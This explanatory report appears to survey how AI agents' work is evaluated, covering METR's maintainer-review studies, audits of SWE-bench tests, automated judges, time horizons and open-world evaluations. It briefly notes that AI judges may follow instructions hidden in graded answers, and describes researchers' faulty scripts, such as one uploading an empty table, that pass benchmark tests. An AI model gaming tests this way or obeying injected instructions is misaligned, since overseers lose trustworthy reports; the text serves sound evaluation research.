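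Even the projects they kept may originally have involved more conversation. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, and reviewers asked them for anything missing. The team kept the clients' wording where it could, but made sure each brief and its files contained everything an agent would need. In the apartment project, the designer chooses the final furniture layout, but the person who will live there would normally want to make that choice and might well ask for a seventh option.

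Brand and Burnham think this clean setup suits freelance work better than office work, since a freelancer usually has less background to learn. They also note that the index's projects, like GDPval's tasks, allow only one attempt. With feedback, a jeweller's client could have told Fable 5 to redo the prongs, and the second version might have been good enough.

The index's projects are therefore still tasks in the testing sense, only larger. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent could complete all of them and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

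## How finished work is judged

Agents' Last Exam grades answers with scripts, GDPval has professionals compare deliverables, and the Remote Labor Index has trained evaluators judge work as a client would. The same piece of work can pass under one of these methods and fail under another.

An evaluator could mark the quarterly sales memo in three ways. The first is an automatic check that compares the memo's figures with an answer key. It takes a second, gives the same result every time and finds a wrong total that a reader might miss. But it doesn't measure whether the memo would make sense to a director. If the key uses finance's convention for returns, the check also fails a memo that uses the sales department's convention, even if the memo explains why.

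An experienced sales manager would accept either convention and would notice if the conclusion didn't follow from the chart. But she would need much longer and probably wouldn't recalculate the totals, and another manager might disagree with her.

An automated judge, an AI model that grades another system's work, is cheaper than the manager and more flexible than the answer key. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on marking legal answers, lists several faults in such judges: their marks vary between runs, they give long answers too much credit, and they may follow instructions hidden in the answers they are marking.

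Software gives the best evidence on how much the choice of judge matters, because the same code can go through both automated tests and human review.

### Code that works but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

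METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. They judged that none of the 15 attempts, including the four that had passed the tests, could be merged (added to the project's official version) without substantial extra work.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
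| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

One task called for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent's version did the same thing as the human one and passed all the tests. But the agent didn't write adequate tests or documentation for it, broke the project's formatting rules and duplicated an existing function.

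METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this attempt and 26 minutes on average to fix the four that had passed. The average is about a third of the time the developers had spent on a whole task, so an attempt that wasn't ready to merge could still have saved a good deal of work. METR acknowledges that the estimates are very rough, and they don't come from the projects' developers.

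Four passing attempts are also a small sample. If half of all test-passing code were ready to merge, a sample of four would include no mergeable code about one time in 16. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and the agent used a basic scaffold. More specific instructions might have fixed several of the problems.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of SWE-bench tasks that experts had screened for unfair tests. It included five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the second half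 of 2025.

METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI model. Knowing the source can affect a review. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers said they would probably accept a person's addition to a project's tests without further explanation if it passed the automatic checks, but only 61.5% said the same about an addition from an AI system. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the source of some changes from the style of the code.

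Maintainers' reviews are also inconsistent. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers approve its code on 25%, the raw gap is 35 points. The adjustment raises the approval rate to about 37%, which narrows the gap to 23 points.

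The study's averages were close to these invented figures, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

Maintainers refused some of the agents' changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. To find out whether small flaws explained the rejections, METR also counted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human-written changes met a similar standard, but the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so small flaws alone don't explain the rejections.

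The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer came from pytest, so it is unclear whether the project or that person was stricter.

The choice of judge also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. When tests were used to grade the work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes. When maintainers graded it, that task length fell to about 8 minutes. METR considers it well established that the difference is large, but SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to establish its exact size.

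METR stresses that the comparison with people was unequal. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce code that maintainers would merge, and it notes that newer models might do better. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. But the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

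Human reviewers miss things too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software run faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had worked. Maintainers are good judges of whether code fits the project, but someone has to time the code to find out whether it runs faster.

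### Correct work that fails

METR's main figures assume that maintainers would refuse all code that fails the tests. METR checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix, but it hadn't chosen those tasks at random. Audits aimed at harder tasks found many more such cases.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix, 18.8% had tests that checked for something the task hadn't required, and 5.1% had other faults.

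One task, for example, is to show type information in the diagrams a program draws. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix fails if its function has a different name. Another task's description covers one mathematical bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original developer fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

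OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, but withdrew this advice after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Human-supervised AI agents investigated these and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% is therefore a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified.

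Not every broken task rejects good work. The engineers found that weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks. The best models had also reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution.

A test that requires a detail the task doesn't state may reward a model for having seen the solution in training. One SWE-bench Verified task, for example, requires a parameter called "edit_only" without naming it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

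Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI models to look for overly strict tests, and the models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. When they regraded 2,186 rejected fixes with the loosened tests, 61% passed, enough to raise a leading agent's score by up to 12 percentage points.

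Some of those fixes may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more code pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected fixes passed. They also cite research in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted. A benchmark can therefore be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and the two errors may not cancel out.

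If SWE-bench Verified rejects more good fixes than METR found, the true gap between its scores and maintainers' decisions is smaller than 24 points. This wouldn't change the finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the code that passed the tests, because that finding doesn't involve code that failed.

Repairing such a benchmark takes a lot of work. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that earlier reviews had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. In most of these cases, the grading setup was faulty or the tests required something the instructions didn't state. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team kept the correction only if that solution passed. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642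 tasks. A leading model's failures on the original set may therefore have been due more to faulty tasks than to the model.

### The part of the work that a score covers

Weak and overly strict tests are easier to spot if someone writes down what the work requires before looking at the tests. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark authors report four things about each task. The last column applies their proposal to the sales memo.

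| Field | Question | Sales memo |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | What kind of work is this? | Analysis |
| Tested setting | What does the system start with, and in what role? | An analyst with two spreadsheets, a price list and exchange rates |
| Required work product | What must the next person receive? | A one-page memo with correct figures and one chart |
| Evaluated result | What does the score check? | Whether the regional totals match the answer key |

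The script checks the totals but not the chart, even though the task asks for one. Hua and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when the task or the benchmark's stated purpose requires something that the score doesn't cover. The benchmark's author should add a check or make a narrower claim. The script also doesn't check whether the director approved the memo, but this is a scope boundary because the task never asked for approval. The score is still valid, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the director's decision.

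Hua and colleagues looked for evaluation gaps in APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. They read the tests for all 25 public tasks in which an agent connects business systems, and checked whether the tests compare the result with the data it should contain. The tests did so fully in 12 tasks, partly in 10 and not at all in three. In the 13 tasks without a full comparison, an agent could change some of the data and still pass.

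In one of these tasks, an agent has to upload a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that its script runs and leaves a non-empty file of the right format in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled all the email addresses. All three passed the six tests, but they failed once the team added a check that compared the uploaded rows with the original list. The correct solution still passed.

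In another task, the agent has to archive records from a ticketing system. A script passed all 14 tests by uploading an empty table and reporting zero tickets, without ever contacting the system.

Hua and colleagues ran faulty scripts for only these two tasks and judged the other 11 by reading the test code. The audit also doesn't measure how often real agents get credit for wrong data, so it can't be used to correct an APEX-SWE score. But it suggests that gaps are more likely in tasks that ask for a collection of records, where a benchmark author can easily forget to check every row. Eleven of the 13 tasks with gaps are of this kind, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks ask for a single record or value.

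Expert graders can notice omissions that a checklist doesn't cover. In GDPval, experts compare whole deliverables. One of its tasks asks for a tool to assess the risk of grant applicants, and the request mentions an exception for conflicts of interest. The public marking scheme for this task omits the exception, so an automated judge that applied only the scheme could give full marks to a tool that lacks the exception.

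### An AI model as the client

CAIS tested whether an automated judge could replace the people who evaluate work for the Remote Labor Index. It gave an agent the AI system's deliverable and the professional's. The agent opened both in the appropriate programs, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether the AI system's work was acceptable.

CAIS calibrated the judge on four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of these models' deliverables overall, so CAIS adjusted the judge's acceptance threshold until the judge also accepted about 3%. CAIS then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

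| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on 43 of the 240 projects (17.9%), while people accepted it on 15. The judge therefore accepted at least 28 deliverables that people had rejected.

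CAIS's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To evaluate an apartment design, an agent has to open the 3D model in the right program, rotate it and compare it with the pictures. Current agents are weakest at operating such software, so an agent acting as judge can easily accept an attractive image and miss the crude model behind it, as in GPT-5.5's bathroom design.

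This probably also explains why the calibration didn't carry over. A threshold can produce the right total for one group of models without picking out the right projects. If a judge relies partly on appearance, it will make few mistakes while most deliverables look bad, but it will make more once new models produce polished work with hidden faults.

The judge still ranked the models in much the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). Ranking is easier because a judge that is too generous to every model can still put them in the right order. CAIS therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work agents can do.

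Scale Labs reports that the human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged carefully, because agents were failing nearly every project when the index launched. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time.

Studies of exam marking also find that a judge can rank work well and still give it the wrong marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the marks of two AI models correlated equally well with people's but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading a judge to a newer version could shift its marks by as much as 13% of the scale. Averaging several runs made the marks more stable but no more accurate. Adjusting a judge's scale to match people's marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment could correct.

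The sample for such a correction has to resemble the work the judge will mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether an AI judge could stand in for a human expert. GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI models. The result is tentative, because the study had few human reviewers and they often disagreed widely about the same answer, but it suggests that success at marking students' work is not enough to qualify a judge for a benchmark of AI systems.

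Automated judges do better when the text they are given contains everything they need. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 automated setups on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, each of whom had been marked by two people. The best setup had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two human markers differed by 2.61 on average. But adding a short instruction to be strict ruined the marks given by 14 of the 17 openly available models, and three of them stopped marking altogether.

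In legal marking, *SoK* finds that a marking scheme written for the particular task improves agreement between automated and human graders the most. With such a scheme, an automated grader could probably check whether the sales memo states its convention for returns.

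## From single tasks to long work: duration, errors and reliability

Most benchmark tasks take a professional a few hours at most. The quarterly sales analysis takes most of a week, and looking after a company's sales reporting takes all year. Task scores are evidence about such work only if we know how an agent's chance of success changes as the work gets longer. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, is the best-known attempt to measure this change.

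### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and each task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

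Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and automatic scoring marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. These invented values are close to the ones METR first published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 and 15 minutes.

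The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" on this scale might therefore take someone who knows the project less than half an hour.

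In the original study, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

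When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then it had enlarged the set to 228 tasks (METR, 2026), but only 31 take eight hours or longer. When an agent succeeds at most of the long tasks, a few failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. The value for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

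### Does messiness slow the trend?

METR's tasks are deliberately self-contained, with clear success criteria. To check how much this matters, three raters looked for 16 "messiness" factors in all but the very short tasks. The factors include having to seek out information, working in an environment that changes by itself, having no way to check an answer, and not knowing exactly what earns a good score. A task gets one point for each factor present. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

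Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered their success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. By these definitions, the benchmark version of the sales analysis would score about 1, because the agent can't check its answer. The company version would score at least 5, because the analyst also has to find the missing orders, finance changes the figures while she works, no script marks the memo, and the director never said what he wanted. Four extra points would lower an agent's chance of success by about 32 percentage points, if the estimate from software tasks also holds for office work.

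But messiness didn't slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the set. So agents seem to reach a given success rate later on messier tasks, but they still improve. The evidence covers only mildly messy tasks, though, none scoring 9 or above. The raters' list included only factors that METR expected to trouble the models of the time, so the 8-point effect is probably overstated for later models.

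Some kinds of mess don't hurt agents more than people. In one task, the agent has to find a fact in "the AR report" among a collection of files. Kwa and colleagues made a harder version by giving the files meaningless names and not saying which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

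### How errors accumulate

Longer work has more steps to get wrong, which is the simplest reason to expect it to be harder. If a job has ten steps, an agent does each correctly 95% of the time, and one error ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps, the probability falls to about 36%. To succeed on 95% of ten-step jobs, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. This calculation is a special case of Kremer's O-ring formula.

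If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, each step is correct 97.5% of the time and the ten-step job succeeds 78% of the time. A twenty-step job then succeeds 60% of the time, the same rate as a ten-step job without the repairs. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of work an agent can do at a given level of success, which is one way modest improvements in accuracy can produce fast-growing horizons.

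But an agent that reviews its own work can also change correct answers into wrong ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a preprint on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, cites experiments in which asking models to reconsider had this effect. If the agent corrects half of its errors but also makes 2% of its correct steps wrong, the ten-step job succeeds only 64% of the time. At 2.6%, the review no longer improves the success rate.

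The steps also may not be independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that answered without first reasoning at length. When it did reason this way, the model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate at its hundredth turn. Dependence can also make the multiplication too pessimistic. If ten regional totals all rely on the same convention for returns, an agent may get all ten right or all ten wrong depending on whether it understands the convention. An agent with a 95% chance of understanding it would then get the whole table right 95% of the time, not the 60% that multiplication gives.

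### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data. He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the work, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t ÷ h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The steps in a task need not be equal in length. The chance of completing a 60-minute task is the same whether it is divided into six 10-minute pieces or into one 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces.

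The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Ord compared the fits by eye and judged that his curve, with one parameter per agent, fitted the original results about as well as METR's, which uses two. He called for a formal test.

Published figures for two agents fall on both sides of the prediction.

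| Agent and date of the figures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

For Opus 4.5 on METR's older set of tasks, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR reported. The half-life model was clearly too optimistic about this agent's reliability on shorter tasks, and it may be too pessimistic about longer ones. For a task of about 19 hours, four times the 50% horizon, it predicts a 6% chance of success, while METR's curve through the reported 50% and 80% horizons gives 31%.

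Some of this gap probably comes from the measurements. METR's curve has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon separately, and METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, after publishing the figures for Opus 4.5. Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks also tend to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the best models (METR, 2026). METR's rough corrections would cut the 50% horizon by 30% and raise the 80% horizon by 20%. For Opus 4.5, this gives a ratio of 0.16, still half of what Ord's model predicts. But METR can't rule out cutting the 50% horizon by as much as 60% and raising the 80% horizon by as much as 50%, which would bring the ratio to 0.35.

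Ord points out that differences between tasks could also explain the ratio. If the chance of failure per minute is higher for some kinds of work than others, the success rate for each kind can follow its own half-life, while the average falls more slowly on long tasks than a single half-life would predict.

Ord found a similar pattern in people. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) People may be better at recovering from their mistakes, but the data also mix people of different ability, and many of the failures came from people giving up.

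### When longer work isn't harder

Outside METR's tasks, the length of a task is often a much weaker predictor of whether an agent will succeed. In the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons for it. Some tasks that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, can be beyond an agent, while an agent can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

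The flat line is based on few successes. Even Claude Fable 5 passed only 38 projects, so each group has just a handful when they are split by length. A moderate decline could easily go undetected, but a curve as steep as METR's would probably have shown up, because the projects range from short commissions to hundreds of hours.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has far more data. Its survey draws on a pool of more than 10,000 O\*NET tasks that language models might speed up. The July version covers 6,648 of these tasks, with 12,078 examples and more than 60,000 ratings. GPT-5 wrote each example as a scenario of about 150 words, and five models from a set of 41 answered it. People with experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was at least minimally sufficient without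 editing.

By this standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long, and the researchers detected no decline in roughly half of the job families. In their March version, Mertens and colleagues also fitted METR's data and found a slope about 3.5 times as steep as in their own data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed this.

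Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress is more like a rising tide, which raises success rates on short and long tasks together, than a wave that suddenly reaches tasks of a certain length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%.

The flat curve also makes time horizons very unstable. In the March version, leading models of early 2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours, compared with 8 to 15 minutes on METR's tasks. Raising the standard from "minimally sufficient" to "average quality" cut the three hours to 9 minutes, because when the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the success rate greatly shifts the point where it crosses 50%. The same effect makes horizons seem to double very quickly, every 2.7 months in the July version, so the rise in the success rate is a better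 measure of progress here.

### What the hours consist of

These findings conflict only if an hour of human work means the same thing in each study. METR counts work as one long task only if it is hard to split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. Longer METR tasks therefore have more steps at which an agent can go wrong.

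An animated video may take a freelancer 40 hours because there are many frames to draw. An agent that can draw one frame well may be able to draw the rest, and a weak frame doesn't necessarily spoil the others. The number of hours then reflects the amount of output more than the risk of failure.

Mixing different kinds of work can also hide the effect of project length. Suppose an agent passes 60% of short coding projects and 40% of long ones, but only 10% of short music projects and 5% of long ones. If four fifths of the short projects are music and four fifths of the long ones are coding, its overall success rate rises from 20% on short projects to 33% on long ones, even though it does worse on long projects of both kinds. Something similar may be happening in the Remote Labor Index, which combines very different trades.

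Differences between occupations can't explain much of the result from Mertens and colleagues, because their slope stays shallow when they control for occupation. The format of their test probably explains more. Every scenario contains all the information needed for an answer, and no answer exceeds 700 words. In one example, which a rater thought would take a week, the task is to plan a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing firm. A person might spend that week talking to the two factories, the union and possible mentors. The model has to write a plausible outline, which isn't much more work than outlining a one-day course.

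The durations are also guesses, which the raters mostly made after reading the models' answers. Random errors in those guesses would flatten the curve too. The study is therefore good evidence that models can write adequate text about large pieces of work, but weak evidence that they could carry out a week of work in which steps depend on earlier ones.

METR's curve isn't purely an effect of task length either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost in a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The choice of tasks also matters. The METR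 author says they mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in a year or two.

The number of hours the quarterly sales analysis takes therefore doesn't reliably predict, on its own, whether an agent will succeed. If the analysis takes a week because forty regions have to be summarised in the same way, an agent that can do one region can probably do most of them. METR's steep curve is a better guide when the work takes that long because every correction from finance changes what the analyst has to do next.

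### The same score, different reliability

An agent with a 50% success rate might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others, or it might have an even chance on every task. METR reports that GPT-5 fell between these two cases on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

How much a second attempt helps depends on how success is spread across tasks. If a model had an even chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise the share of tasks completed at least once from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming an even chance on the third of tasks with mixed results, the share would rise only to 58%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded for the second one to be useful.

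*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, proposes measuring such differences separately from average success. Its twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request or a tool fails.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches how often it is right.
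- Safety is whether it keeps to its constraints and how much harm its failures do.

The preprint's main finding is that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Its tests use existing agent benchmarks, so they measure how agents behave on bounded tasks, not over months of work.

A firm may prefer the more predictable of two agents even if its average performance is lower. If an agent always fails on reports with foreign currencies, the firm can give those reports to a person, but if it fails on one report in five at random, someone has to check every report.

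Very high reliability is also hard to measure. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Why ten-minute tasks still need people

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon on METR's chart, at about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI hadn't taken over most work that takes less than an hour. The essay uses writing emails as its main example and offers three explanations.

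Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. If METR had measured them on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. In an earlier test of simple tasks in ordinary computer programs, which took people under two minutes, the best agents succeeded a little over 40% of the time, compared with about 73% for people. Agents have improved since, but the METR author reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

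Many tasks also need more than a 50% chance of success. Extending METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute. As Epoch AI acknowledges, this extrapolation is crude, and people don't succeed 99% of the time either.

The explanation most relevant to execution work is that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job. It can't follow up on a conversation about a project without access to what the two people said. Some of this missing context is easy to supply, for example by giving the model access to a calendar, but recording people's conversations for it would raise much harder problems of privacy and security.

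Longer horizons have weakened the argument from reliability since then, but an agent with a longer horizon doesn't necessarily know what the recipient wants. Epoch AI also points out that if automating every one-second task were enough, one could automate the whole economy by dividing all work into one-second tasks. But dividing work so finely would multiply the overhead of splitting a job between workers, such as passing on context.

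Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap remains large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart implies. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. However, employees may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

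## Open-ended tests in real settings

An agent asked to answer a job offer or find missing orders could get the context it needs if it could use real accounts and write to the people involved. Open-world evaluations, the last of the five levels that Kapoor and colleagues distinguish, usually test agents under these conditions. Their survey describes ten of these evaluations, which companies and researchers ran between February 2025 and March 2026.

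### Five criteria and a procedure

Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria to tell an open-world evaluation from a benchmark.

| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many steps that depend on one another |
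| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may step in when something incidental blocks the agent |
| Method of evaluation | An average score | A close reading of what the agent did |

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. In Claude Plays Pokemon, for example, Anthropic had a model play a children's video game on a public livestream, and the model spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game. The game was a closed environment, but playing it was a single long task that people judged by watching. Conversely, an agent's work in a real company isn't automatically an evaluation. Anthropic used agents to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser mainly so that the flaws could be fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documented what the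 agents had done.

They recommend that evaluators first choose a long task and state which ability it is meant to test. The evaluators then do dry runs to find faults in the setup, and decide which kinds of human help to allow. During the real run, they log everything the agent does and record when, why and how anyone helped it. Afterwards they read the logs, publish them and report the cost.

For the quarterly sales analysis, a dry run on last quarter's figures might show that the agent's account can't open the sales database. Someone in IT could fix this without affecting the test. But if that person also mentioned the missing northern orders, the evaluators would need to report the remark as help.

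### Publishing an app

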